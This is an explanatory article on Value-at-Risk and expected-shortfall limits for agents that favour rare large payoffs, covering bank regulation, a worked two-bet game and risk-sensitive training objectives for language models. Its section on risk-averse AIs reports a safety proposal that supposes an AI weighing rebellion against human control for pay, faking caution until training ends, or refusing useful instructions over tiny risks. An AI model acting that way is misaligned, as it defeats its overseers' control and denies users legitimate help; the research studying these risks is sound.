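# Terminal and per-step risk limits on agents that favour rare large payoffs

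## The agent, the limit and where the limit is checked

A risk limit bounds the losses to which an agent may expose itself or the people it acts for. Banks set such limits for their traders, supervisors set them for banks, and engineers set them for programs that bet, trade or spend money. Most of the mathematics grew out of the theory of portfolio choice in finance. An agent that profits from rare, extreme outcomes is hard to limit because it has a reason to seek out whatever exposure the limit still allows. How much it can find depends partly on how the limit measures loss and partly on whether the limit is checked only at the end of the run or at every step.

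In the standard setting, an agent acts over several steps, at each one choosing an action, such as a stake or a portfolio, whose result depends on chance. At the end, called the horizon, it has an outcome W(T), usually an amount of wealth. A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of u(W(T)). The shape of u determines the agent's attitude to risk. If u is concave, each further unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, so the agent refuses a fair coin toss for money. An agent with convex u accepts the toss, and one with linear u is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only the average outcome. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) studies agents whose utility is concave over gains and convex over losses.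 This shape can arise from limited liability, where the agent's own loss is capped and others bear the rest.

A risk limit adds a condition to this problem. The agent still maximises expected utility, but only over plans that it can afford and that keep some measure of risk below a set figure. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) put the limit inside the agent's own optimisation in this way. Earlier work had mostly studied how to estimate risk measures, or what properties they have as summaries of a portfolio. But a measure that describes a given portfolio well may be a poor guide to the portfolio an agent picks when that measure is the only limit on its risk.

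### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

Two measures dominate. Both start from the loss L, which is starting wealth minus final wealth, and both need a level α, a small probability such as 1% or 5% that marks off the tail of bad outcomes. Value at Risk, or VaR, is the loss that the agent exceeds with probability equal to the level. Where probability comes in lumps there may be no such number exactly, and the definition becomes

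VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ α.

Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average loss in the worst cases, their share being the level:

ES(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(s) ds.

The integral covers the worst outcomes, starting from the most extreme, up to a total probability of α. Armstrong and Brigo write the same quantity in terms of payoffs instead of losses, with the sign reversed. Practitioners often quote 1 − α instead of α, so a "97.5% confidence level" in a banking document corresponds to α = 2.5% here.

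Two gambles show how far the measures can diverge.

| Case | Probability | Loss in gamble A | Loss in gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.06 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst | 0.04 | 20 | 1,000 |
| **VaR at level 5%** | | **10** | **10** |
| **ES at level 5%** | | **18** | **802** |

The VaR is the smallest loss for which the chance of losing more is 5% or below. The chance of losing more than 0 is 10%, which is too high, and the chance of losing more than 10 is 4%, so the VaR is 10 for both gambles. The ES is the average loss over the worst 5% of probability, made up of the 4% where the worst case happens and one percentage point of the bad case. For gamble A that gives (0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 18, and for gamble B (0.04 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 802. If the worst loss in B were 100,000, its ES would rise to 80,002 and its VaR would still be 10.

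The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the international standard for banks' trading risks, defines ES slightly differently, as the average of all losses exceeding the VaR. This would give 20 and 1,000 for the two gambles. The two definitions agree unless the probability of a single loss amount falls partly inside the tail and partly outside it, as the 6% does here.

A limit on VaR is equivalent to setting a floor for final wealth and requiring P(W(T) ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α, which is often easier to work with. Basak and Shapiro point out that this form covers two familiar extremes. When α = 1 the condition always holds, so the agent is unconstrained, and when α = 0 wealth may never end below the floor, which is known as portfolio insurance.

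Banks use VaR and ES to control their trading desks' positions, and supervisors use them to work out how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. Machine-learning researchers use ES to train cautious agents, and mostly call it conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Bank regulators are moving from VaR to ES. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank that relies on its own models to compute ES every day, at a level of 2.5% and over a base horizon of ten days. The same chapter still requires VaR for losses from defaults, at a level of 0.1% over one year, and banks also test their models by comparing daily profits and losses with VaR. Canada and Japan already apply the new framework. The European Union will apply it from 1 January 2027, with temporary relief for three years, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel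 III Market Risk Rules* (June 2026). The Parliament and the Council still had time to object to the relief when that statement was published. The United Kingdom will start on the same day but has postponed the internal models to 1 January 2028, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). In the United States, a March 2026 fact sheet from the Federal Reserve (2026) set out a proposal to replace the VaR-based measure with one based on ES. The rule was still not final at the start of December, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected it to be completed before the end of the year, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

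### Once, at every step, or out of one budget

To turn a formula for VaR or ES into a limit, someone must decide which loss to put into it and when.

A terminal limit applies once, to the distribution of the outcome at the end of the horizon, using probabilities calculated at the start. The floor condition above is a terminal limit because it depends only on W(T). Wealth may move in any way before T, provided that the final distribution meets the condition.

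A per-step limit applies again at every step. The person or program that runs the check at time t takes the agent's current wealth and current position, projects the possible loss over a short evaluation window of length h, and requires that

VaR (or ES) of W(t) − W(t+h), given everything known at time t, ≤ the limit at time t.

The limit may be a fixed sum or a share of current wealth. Armstrong and Brigo note that practice is closer to a per-step limit than to a terminal one, since firms recompute the VaR of a portfolio as new information comes in. Banking standards have the same form, since the Basel Committee expects a bank to meet its capital requirement continuously, including at the close of each business day. The requirement doesn't ban any trade, but in effect it caps the positions a bank can hold with a given amount of capital.

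How often the check runs and how far ahead it looks are separate choices. Under the Basel rules, the check runs daily and looks ahead over a base window of ten days. The European relief measures change only the interval between checks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lets banks run their internal models weekly instead of daily. According to the regulation, few banks anywhere have adopted internal models for market risk. The others compute their requirement from standardised formulas.

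A carried-over budget is one allowance for the whole run, reduced by what earlier steps have used. If b(t) is what remains before step t, then b(t+1) = b(t) minus the use at step t, and the agent may not use more than it has left. "Use" can mean money staked, lost or spent. A per-step limit of 10 resets after each step, so it permits a total of 1,000 over a hundred steps, while a carried-over budget of 10 permits a total of 10 over the same run.

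### A game of two bets

These limits can be compared by hand in a two-round game. The agent starts with 100. In each round it may stake any part of its money on an even-money bet, which returns double the stake if it wins and nothing if it loses. The agent wins each round with probability 0.6, independently of the other round. It may also bet on losing the round, again at even money, and that bet succeeds with probability 0.4. The agent keeps any money it does not stake, and it cannot borrow, so its wealth cannot fall below zero.

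The four possible results are WW, WL, LW and LL, where W is a won round and L is a lost one. Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. A plan sets the first stake and, for each outcome of the first round, the second stake. Each plan has a payoff table, which lists the amount the agent finishes with under each of the four results.

A payoff of one unit in a single result, and nothing in the other three, costs the agent 0.25. For WW, the agent stakes 0.25 on winning the first round, which yields 0.50, then stakes all of that on winning the second, which yields 1. For WL, it stakes the 0.50 on losing the second round instead. LW and LL work the same way, starting with a bet on losing the first round. The cost doesn't depend on the probabilities, because the bets pay even money whichever side the agent takes. A payoff table with entries a, b, c and d for WW, WL, LW and LL therefore costs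 0.25 × (a + b + c + d), the average of its entries.

Conversely, the agent can reach any table of non-negative payoffs with average 100, and the stakes follow by working backwards:

- After a win in round one it needs wealth (a + b)/2, and it stakes (a − b)/2 on winning round two.
- After a loss in round one it needs wealth (c + d)/2, and it stakes (c − d)/2 on winning round two.
- Its stake in round one is half the difference between those two wealths, (a + b − c − d)/4.

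A negative stake means a bet on losing. For example, the table 160/80/60/100 has an average of 100. The agent needs 120 after a win and 80 after a loss, so it first stakes 20. After a win it stakes 40 on winning again, and finishes with 160 or 80. After a loss it stakes 20 on losing again, and finishes with 60 if it then wins or 100 if it loses again. No stake exceeds the money in hand, and this holds for every table without negative entries.

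A market is called complete if the agent can buy any payoff table at a definite price. Basak and Shapiro use a complete market with continuous trading instead of two rounds. Completeness lets them reduce the dynamic problem to a choice of final payoffs under one budget equation, which in the game is 0.25 × (a + b + c + d) = 100. A terminal limit can be added directly to this reduced problem because it also concerns only the final payoffs. A per-step limit restricts the stakes, so analysing it requires the three formulas above.

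### What the agent does without a limit

One unit costs the same in each of the four results, but the results are not equally likely, so the units differ in expected value. The price-to-probability ratio measures this difference. It is the price of one unit paid in a given result divided by that result's probability. The lower the ratio, the less each unit of expected money costs in that result.

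| Result | Probability | Price of one unit | Price-to-probability ratio | Payoff, risk-neutral agent | Payoff, logarithmic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 400 | 144 |
| WL | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0 | 96 |
| LW | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0 | 96 |
| LL | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 0 | 64 |
| Mean payoff | | | | 144 | 108.16 |

A risk-neutral agent cares only about the mean. Each unit spent on WW returns an expected 0.36/0.25 = 1.44 units, against 0.96 for WL or LW and 0.64 for LL. So it spends all 100 on WW, which is equivalent to staking everything in both rounds. It finishes with either 400 or nothing, with a mean of 144 and a 0.64 probability of ruin.

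An agent with logarithmic utility, u(W) = ln W, spreads its money across the results. At the best table, the last unit of money spent must add the same expected utility in every result, or the agent could gain by shifting money from one result to another. Since the slope of ln W is 1/W, probability divided by payoff must be the same multiple of the price for every result. With equal prices, the payoffs must be proportional to the probabilities, and an average of 100 fixes them at 400 times the probability: 144, 96, 96 and 64. Working backwards from these payoffs gives a stake of a fifth of current wealth each time: 20 out of 100 at first, then 24 out of 120 after a win or 16 out of 80 after a loss. This agent would never copy the risk-neutral one, because ln W falls without bound as W approaches zero, so no gain elsewhere could make up for a chance of ending with nothing.

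The logarithmic plan also gives different figures under the three kinds of limit. With a terminal check at the 20% level, its VaR is 4, because the agent finishes more than 4 below its starting wealth only after LL, which has probability 0.16. Its ES at that level is (0.16 × 36 + 0.04 × 4) / 0.20 = 29.6. With a check at each round and one round as the evaluation window, VaR and ES both equal the stake at any level below 40%, because the agent loses its stake with probability 0.4. The stake is 20 in the first round and, in the second, 24 after a win or 16 after a loss. For the risk-neutral plan, the terminal VaR and ES at the 20% level are both 100, and the per-round figures are 100 in the first round and 200 in the second after a win.

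Suppose the logarithmic agent is subject to a terminal limit, a VaR of at most 4 at the 20% level. Its plan complies because, at the start of the game, its chance of finishing more than 4 down is 16%. If it loses the first round, that chance rises to 40%. The plan still complies, because the limit applies to the probabilities at the start, but repeating the test with the updated probabilities would show a breach. A stake budget of 40, with any unused amount carried over to the next round, would constrain the agent after a win instead. After staking 20 in the first round, it would have 20 left for the second. That would cover the 16 it prefers to stake after a loss, but not the 24 it prefers after a win.

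## Why an optimiser comes to favour rare large payoffs

The risk-neutral agent in the game of two bets stakes everything for a chance at 400 and finishes with either 400 or nothing. An agent's result can also depend on a rare disaster at the other end of the distribution. A limit on losses affects these two kinds of tail exposure very differently, though they are easy to confuse.

### Long shots and disaster cover

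A buyer of long shots accepts many small losses for a rare large gain, like someone who plays the lottery. A seller of protection collects many small gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss, like someone who insures a single house. The buyer and seller of a ticket that costs 1 and pays 1,000 with probability 0.05% are on opposite sides of the same contract.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Usual result (99.95%) | −1 | +1 |
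| Rare result (0.05%) | +999 | −999 |
| Mean result | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| VaR at level 1% | 1 | −1 |
| ES at level 1% | 1 | 49 |
| ES at level 1% if the prize is 1,000,000 | 1 | 49,999 |

The buyer's VaR and ES both equal the stake, since the buyer can't lose more than that and nearly always loses it. Making the prize a thousand times larger changes neither figure. The seller's VaR is −1, which is a gain. As with gamble B earlier, only ES reflects the size of the seller's rare loss.

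A loss limit therefore restricts a buyer of long shots only by capping the amount staked. Under a per-step limit of 1, an agent can buy one ticket at each of 1,000 steps, which gives it a 61% chance of never winning and losing the full 1,000.

An agent can acquire the seller's kind of exposure without selling anything. Suppose it starts with 127, stakes 1 on winning a round of the even-money game, doubles the stake after each loss, and stops at the first win or after seven losses. If it wins each round with probability 0.6, it has a 99.84% chance of finishing 1 ahead and a 0.16% chance of losing all 127. At the 1% level, its terminal VaR is −1 and its ES is about 20.

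### Linear utility and compounding

Repeated bets at good odds lead a risk-neutral agent to long shots, even though it does not favour them for their own sake. It would turn down the lottery ticket, which returns only 0.50 on average, and would sell one.

In the game, each unit staked on winning adds 0.2 to the agent's mean wealth, however rich it already is. With one round left, wealth w has a mean final value of 1.2w if the agent stakes everything, and less if it holds something back. With two rounds left the value is 1.2 × 1.2w, and with n rounds left it is 1.2ⁿw, so staking everything maximises mean final wealth in every round. Over ten rounds the mean grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, about 6.2. But the agent loses everything unless it wins all ten rounds, which has probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165. If it starts with 100 and wins them all, it finishes with 102,400.

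The logarithmic agent, which stakes a fifth of its wealth each round, has a mean wealth of only 148 after ten rounds, but its median is 122, compared with zero for the risk-neutral agent. Each extra round raises the risk-neutral agent's mean by 20% and cuts its chance of keeping anything by 40%, so a longer horizon turns a fairly ordinary gamble into a long shot.

### Convex pay and limited liability

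An agent with convex utility accepts gambles even at bad odds. If u(W) = W² and the agent has 100, keeping the money gives a utility of 10,000, while buying the lottery ticket gives an expected utility of about 10,400. So the agent buys the ticket, even though the average payout is half the price.

A pay scheme can produce such a utility function even in someone who did not start with one. Suppose a trader manages 100 of someone else's money and receives 10% of any profit but bears no share of a loss. The trader can stake the whole sum on an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.4. The trader's expected bonus is 4, compared with zero for leaving the money alone. The owner's 100 falls to 80 on average, and to 76 after the bonus.

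Limited liability has the same effect, but it does so by capping the agent's losses instead of adding to its gains. If the ticket seller now offers a prize of 4,000 and still charges 1, each sale loses 1 on average for whoever bears the full cost. But a seller who owns only 10 can't lose more than 10, and so gains about 0.99 per sale on average. If the ticket wins, most of the unpaid prize becomes someone else's loss. The threat of forced termination can push an agent towards long shots in a similar way.

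Armstrong and Brigo argue that this kind of behaviour can look irrational only because the observer is measuring the wrong quantity. A trader who risks enormous losses may lose only a job and perhaps a reputation, even if the bank fails, so the choice makes sense in terms of the trader's own pay.

### S-shaped utility

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk over gains and to seek it over losses. Their utility function measures the outcome x from a benchmark, such as starting wealth:

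u(x) = x^γ for x > 0, and u(x) = −λ(−x)^γ for x < 0,

with λ > 0 and γ between 0 and 1. A λ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. When γ is below 1, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

Velez (2026), in *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, trains agents using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, γ = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values, a certain loss of 100 has a utility of −129, and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected utility of −98. The agent prefers the gamble, and would still prefer it with a possible loss of up to about 1,369. Loss aversion doesn't change this preference, because λ multiplies both utilities equally.

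What matters for risk limits is how u behaves when losses are very large. Armstrong and Brigo call a utility function "risk-seeking in the left tail" if there are constants c > 0, η strictly between 0 and 1, and N ≤ 0 such that

u(x) > −c|x|^η for every x ≤ N.

The Kahneman–Tversky formula meets the condition whenever γ < 1. So does any utility function with a floor, including under limited liability. With c = 1 and η = 0.5, for example, a 1% chance of losing 100 lowers the agent's expected utility by at most 0.1, a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 by at most 0.01, and a 0.0001% chance of losing a million by at most 0.001. The expected loss in money is 1 in all three cases. The agent can therefore make a loss larger and rarer until it barely reduces expected utility. Armstrong and Brigo use this to show that a terminal ES limit can leave such an agent's best attainable utility unchanged.

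Velez tested the same S-shaped function on a small scale in learned agents, which cross a grid beside a cliff while a random wind pushes them towards the edge. In one version, reaching the goal pays 100 and falling pays 3. An agent trained on expected return always took the safe path. One trained on prospect theory, which combines the S-shaped function with a tendency to overweight small probabilities, took the risky path 28% of the time. Velez had set its benchmark near the best return on the risky path, so the safe path counted as a loss. In a version where falling cost 30, the prospect-theory agent was the more cautious one and took the safest path in 79% of runs. How much risk an agent with an S-shaped function takes therefore depends heavily on where its benchmark lies.

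### Scoring the best of k attempts

A training objective can create a preference for extreme outcomes even if nobody chose a convex utility function. Developers often let a language model attempt a problem k times and keep the best answer, and some train the model for that use.

Let F(x) be the probability that one attempt scores x or less, and f(x) its density. If the attempts are independent, all k score x or less with probability F(x)^k. That is the distribution function of the best score, and differentiating it gives the density kF(x)^(k−1)f(x). Hence

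E[best of k] = ∫ x · kF(x)^(k−1) · f(x) dx.

An ordinary average uses f(x) where this objective uses kF^(k−1)f(x), so the objective gives each outcome an extra weight of kF^(k−1). For k = 10, this weight is 0.02 at the median, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 10 at the top. The best tenth of outcomes gets 65% of the total weight and the worse half gets 0.1%. Unlike a utility function, the weight depends on an outcome's rank among the agent's own results, not on its size.

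On a single attempt, a method that always scores 1 is better than a gamble that scores 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, because the gamble's expected score is 0.5. Over ten attempts, the gamble succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, so its expected best score is about 3.26, while the sure method's is still 1. The gamble's expected best score is already higher with three attempts.

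The objective also gives disasters almost no weight. The worst tenth of outcomes has a total weight of 0.1¹⁰, so even a loss of a million in each of them lowers the score by only 0.0001. This is reasonable if someone can discard failed attempts without consequence, as with programs that fail their tests. But if all ten attempts are real trades, the gamble brings in 5 on average and the sure method 10.

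Whether the objective favours gambles on a given problem depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) separates pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is fully correct, from max@k, the expected best score when scores vary by degree. It develops training methods for max@k in programming, where the score can be the number of tests passed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, which always rises with p, so the policy that is best for one attempt at a problem is also best for ten. Training for pass@k does change how effort is divided among problems, because a small improvement on a hard problem counts for more than it would when training for a single attempt. Max@k can reverse the ranking of two methods, as in the example, only when scores are graded.

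Training normally includes regularisation, a term that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimal policies for both objectives and finds that, with right-or-wrong rewards, optimising for k attempts is equivalent to adjusting the strength of regularisation to the difficulty of the task. With graded rewards, the effective strength also depends on each answer's reward, so the equivalence is no longer exact.

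Training for the best of k attempts doesn't always improve the best-of-k score. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared ordinary training with two versions of pass@k training on MATH, a set of maths problems. Ordinary training remained a strong baseline on the test set, whether scored on one attempt or the best of four.

A second family of objectives uses exponential weights. For a reward R, the entropic objective is

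J(β) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], with β > 0.

It approaches the average as β goes to zero and the maximum as β grows. In the example above, the sure method scores higher at β = 0.1 (1 against 0.63), and the gamble scores higher at β = 1 (2.76 against 1). *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses this objective to search for a single excellent solution, such as an unusually fast piece of code, when the quality of the average attempt doesn't matter. Training becomes unstable if β is too large early on. Later, further improvements become harder to find, so a β that is too small leaves almost no learning signal. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) applies the objective to a small model that proposes changes for a second, fixed model to carry out, and resets β for each group of attempts.

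*RiskPO* (2025) weights rewards the other way, emphasising the low end of the distribution so that training concentrates on problems the model still finds difficult. One aim is to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform. A developer may therefore choose a risk-sensitive objective to improve learning, without having a view on what risks the finished agent should take.

### Training AIs to be risk-averse

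The opposite proposal is to give AI systems a strongly concave utility function on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training them so that each further unit of money or computing power is worth less to them. The aim is to make cooperation cheap to buy if an AI turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. The recommended function is

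u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. For a CARA agent, the certain sum worth as much as a gamble R is −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αR)]. This is the entropic objective with β replaced by −α, so the same formula that rewards a search for extremes makes an agent avoid them when the sign changes.

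Suppose such an AI believes that a rebellion against human control would succeed with probability 50% and otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects its developers to pay the promised x dollars with probability 51%. Its utility never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5, however much the AI could seize. Cooperation is better if 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. A risk-neutral AI would demand about 98% of everything it could win by rebelling if it were 51% sure of being paid, and about 56% if it were 90% sure.

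A CARA agent resists very large prizes mainly because its utility has an upper bound. A logarithmic agent's utility has no such bound, so a big enough prize can always tempt it, and it also stakes more as it grows richer. A CARA agent accepts the same bets at any level of wealth, so trainers can work out which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI owns or expects to receive. A CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

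More risk aversion isn't always better. With risk aversion set to α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. At α = 1 it would try to steal the $10, because it values $10 almost as much as any larger sum.

Forethought argues that a very cautious AI can still do work that requires taking risks, because the caution applies to the AI's own resources and its pay can offset it. Hedge funds already do something similar with traders who are cautious about their own money. In the simplest case, an AI that starts with nothing and earns a reward r receives (1/α) ln(1/(1 − br)) dollars, where b is a scaling constant that keeps br below 1. Its utility from the payment is exactly br. With α = 0.01, it receives $29 when br is 0.25, $69 when it is 0.5 and $139 when it is 0.75. This convex pay, which makes a trader reckless with other people's money, makes a risk-averse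 agent risk-neutral about its task. Training with such payments teaches risk aversion only if more than two results are possible, because with only two, every agent tries to make the better one more likely.

The bargain fails if the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. Forethought accepts this and hopes instead that earlier, weaker systems could reveal their goals or help with safety research. Someone else might also try to buy the AI's cooperation, but if the AI trusts them less than its developers, a larger offer doesn't help, for the same reason that a larger prize doesn't make rebellion attractive.

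A harder problem arises with losses, for which CARA utility has no lower bound. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared about human welfare in this way might refuse useful instructions because of tiny risks, or might even try to cause human extinction to prevent a worse future. Paying the AI reduces the problem, since it can spend the money on softening a catastrophe, but Forethought still advises developers not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

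The largest uncertainty is whether an AI that learned caution from small gambles would stay cautious when it had a real chance to seize power. Nobody can safely use such a chance as a training example. An AI with hidden ambitions might also imitate caution until its training ended.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, tested part of the proposal on four open models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026). They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as if it had been given such a description. They then asked the models to choose among gambles in which one option was best for a CARA agent and others suited a risk-neutral or overly cautious agent.

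The two Gemma models learned the character readily and the two Qwen models much less so. On questions in unfamiliar formats, the best versions of the Qwen models chose the intended option in 90% and 95% of cases, against 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers. On the Gemma models, training on worked answers did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test the degree of its risk aversion. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate reward. Dhoot and colleagues build on an earlier study by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, which found that training on small stakes carried over partially to astronomical ones. In both studies the models chose between hypothetical sums, so the results don't show how they would act with real resources.

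### Matching the agent to its user

A user who lets an agent invest their savings may want it to be more cautious than a risk-neutral agent but less cautious than a CARA agent. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, treats the fit between an agent's attitude to risk and its user's as part of making the agent safe. An agent can be a proxy, which adopts its user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets in advance. The choice matters to developers because a reckless agent can expose them to legal and moral responsibility. Imitation, prompting and models of users' preferences could all help calibrate a proxy, but each needs data about what users want, and some ways of collecting it are much more reliable than others.

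*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct way to control risk aversion. Earlier methods based on ES trained a model for one fixed degree of risk aversion, whereas this method trains a single model and lets the user choose the degree each time. This setting is compatible with Forethought's proposal, which concerns the AI's own resources and not its user's.

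Choosing a model for a user also requires knowing the model's existing attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures how strongly a model responds to rising risk separately from its general lean towards caution or boldness. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and varied the sure amount they could take instead. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They think this is probably because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the larger number.

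That neutrality weakened when the payoffs were in dollars and the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 was neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but valued those worth $10 million at about 8% below their mean. Over the same range, Claude Opus 5's valuations fell from about 5% below the mean to about 15% below. A small trial may therefore poorly predict how a model handles a large account. All the gambles had even odds, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models value rare large payoffs.

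Five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues compared also changed their choices according to who would receive the tokens, and all five were more cautious for a human user than for themselves. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.76 when playing for a person. GPT-5.6 gave the same value in both cases.

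## Value at Risk checked at the end of the horizon

A terminal VaR limit sets a floor for final wealth and lets the agent finish below it with probability at most α. It does not restrict how far below the floor the agent can finish. Basak and Shapiro proved that a cautious investor under such a limit can have larger losses in the worst cases than without the limit.

### Insuring the middle and abandoning the worst

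The investor has a concave utility function u whose slope becomes infinite as wealth approaches zero, so it never chooses to finish with nothing. It trades in a complete market. For each state of the world at the horizon, ξ is the state's price divided by its probability. This ratio is high in bad times, when money is scarce.

Without a limit, the investor buys wealth W in each state until marginal utility u′(W) equals yξ, where the constant y makes the plan cost exactly the starting wealth. Final wealth is therefore I(yξ), where I is the inverse of u′, and it falls as ξ rises. For logarithmic utility, final wealth is 1/(yξ).

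A VaR limit with floor F adds a condition on probability, and the proof turns this condition into a bonus. The investor behaves as if it received a fixed extra utility b in every state where its wealth reaches F. In each state it therefore maximises

u(W) − yξW + b (the last term only if W ≥ F).

If I(yξ) is already at or above the floor, the investor keeps it and collects the bonus. Otherwise only two choices can be best: staying at I(yξ), or topping up to exactly F. The bonus is the same everywhere, but the top-up costs more as ξ rises, so beyond some ratio it is no longer worth buying. The size of b puts that cut-off where the abandoned states have a total probability of exactly α. Final wealth then has three regions:

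| Region | Price-to-probability ratio | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Good | ξ < ξ₁ | I(yξ), above the floor |
| Middle | ξ₁ ≤ ξ < ξ₂ | exactly F |
| Bad | ξ ≥ ξ₂ | I(yξ), below the floor |

Here ξ₁ = u′(F)/y, and ξ₂ is the ratio that ξ exceeds with probability α. The investor's tastes and wealth don't affect ξ₂, so every investor of this type abandons the same states, the most expensive ones.

The investor pays for the top-ups in the middle region with money from the other two. In the formula, y rises, which lowers I(yξ) in both good and bad states. One of Basak and Shapiro's examples has a logarithmic investor with starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a level of 1% and a horizon of one year. Their figures imply that wealth drops from 0.9 to about 0.40 where the bad region begins. With no limit, the investor would have about 0.45 there.

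Basak and Shapiro also show that the expected size of large losses is at least as great as without the limit, whether or not they weight the losses by market prices. This result assumes constant relative risk aversion, the family of utility functions that includes the logarithm, and a constant interest rate and reward for risk. In the cases they calculated, losses in the bad region were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit.

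### The logarithmic agent in the game

The game of two bets reproduces this effect. Suppose the agent may finish below 100 with probability at most 20%. It can then finish below 100 only after LL, which has probability 0.16, because WL and LW each have probability 0.24. Without the limit, the logarithmic agent would finish with 144 after WW, 96 after WL or LW, and 64 after LL. With the limit, it has to raise the WL and LW results to 100.

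The agent splits the remaining 200 between WW and LL in proportion to their probabilities, 0.36 to 0.16, which gives 138.5/100/100/61.5. Its VaR at the 20% level falls from 4 to zero, but its ES rises from 29.6 to 30.8. The loss after LL grows from 36 to 38.5, about 7%.

The same table results if the agent buys insurance. It spends 3.85 on a contract that pays 7.7 after WL or LW, and plays its old strategy with the remaining 96.15. The old strategy scales with wealth, so it yields 138.5 after WW, 92.3 after WL or LW, and 61.5 after LL. The contract raises the 92.3 to 100. It pays nothing after LL, so the premium only lowers the agent's wealth there.

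The limit does reduce the average shortfall below 100, from 7.7 to 6.2, because the agent no longer falls slightly short of the floor after WL and LW. The agent values the limited plan only slightly less than its original plan, as equivalent to a certain payment of 104.03 rather than 104.11.

A higher floor makes the worst case even worse. With a floor of 120 and the same 20% level, the agent finishes with 120/120/120/40, and it could meet any floor below 133.3 by taking more from LL. Lowering the level to 15% improves the worst case because the agent must then protect LL as well. With a floor of 100, this means it can't bet at all. The change is abrupt because there are only four results. In Basak and Shapiro's model, lowering the level gradually shrinks the bad region but also reduces wealth in the part that remains.

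### Betting to get back to the floor

The limit also changes how much the agent stakes in each round. Without it, the logarithmic agent always stakes a fifth of its wealth. With the floor at 100, it stakes 19.2 in the first round and, win or lose, 19.2 again in the second. The second stake is 16% of its wealth after a win and 24% after a loss, when it has 80.8 left and needs to win 19.2 to finish at exactly 100. With the floor at 120, the agent stakes half its remaining wealth after a first loss and nothing after a win.

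Basak and Shapiro find the same pattern with continuous trading. In fairly good conditions, an investor under the limit holds less in stocks than it would without one. As conditions approach the edge of the bad region, it holds more, hoping to finish at the floor and accepting a large loss if it fails. Once recovery is too unlikely, it returns to roughly the share of stocks it would hold with no limit. The deviation is greatest near the horizon, when a small change in conditions can make a large difference to final wealth.

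If many investors do this at once, they can move prices. Basak and Shapiro model an economy with one investor who is subject to the limit and one who is not, and find that the limit raises stock-market volatility when the market is falling and lowers it when the market is rising. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, present a model more favourable to VaR, in which the limit usually reduces volatility and makes severe market losses less likely. The exceptions arise mainly when the level is high, so the limit is loose, or when investors consume a large share of their wealth before the horizon.

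In Basak and Shapiro's economy, the limited investor lives on after the VaR limit expires at the horizon, and prices jump at that moment. Berkelaar and colleagues consider it unrealistic for all regulated investors to drop their limits at once, and set up their model to avoid the jump. They still find that the limited investor gambles in very bad states. They compare this with the behaviour of a loss-averse investor, who protects a reference level of wealth most of the time but takes risky bets to recover after falling below it.

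### Limiting the size of the loss

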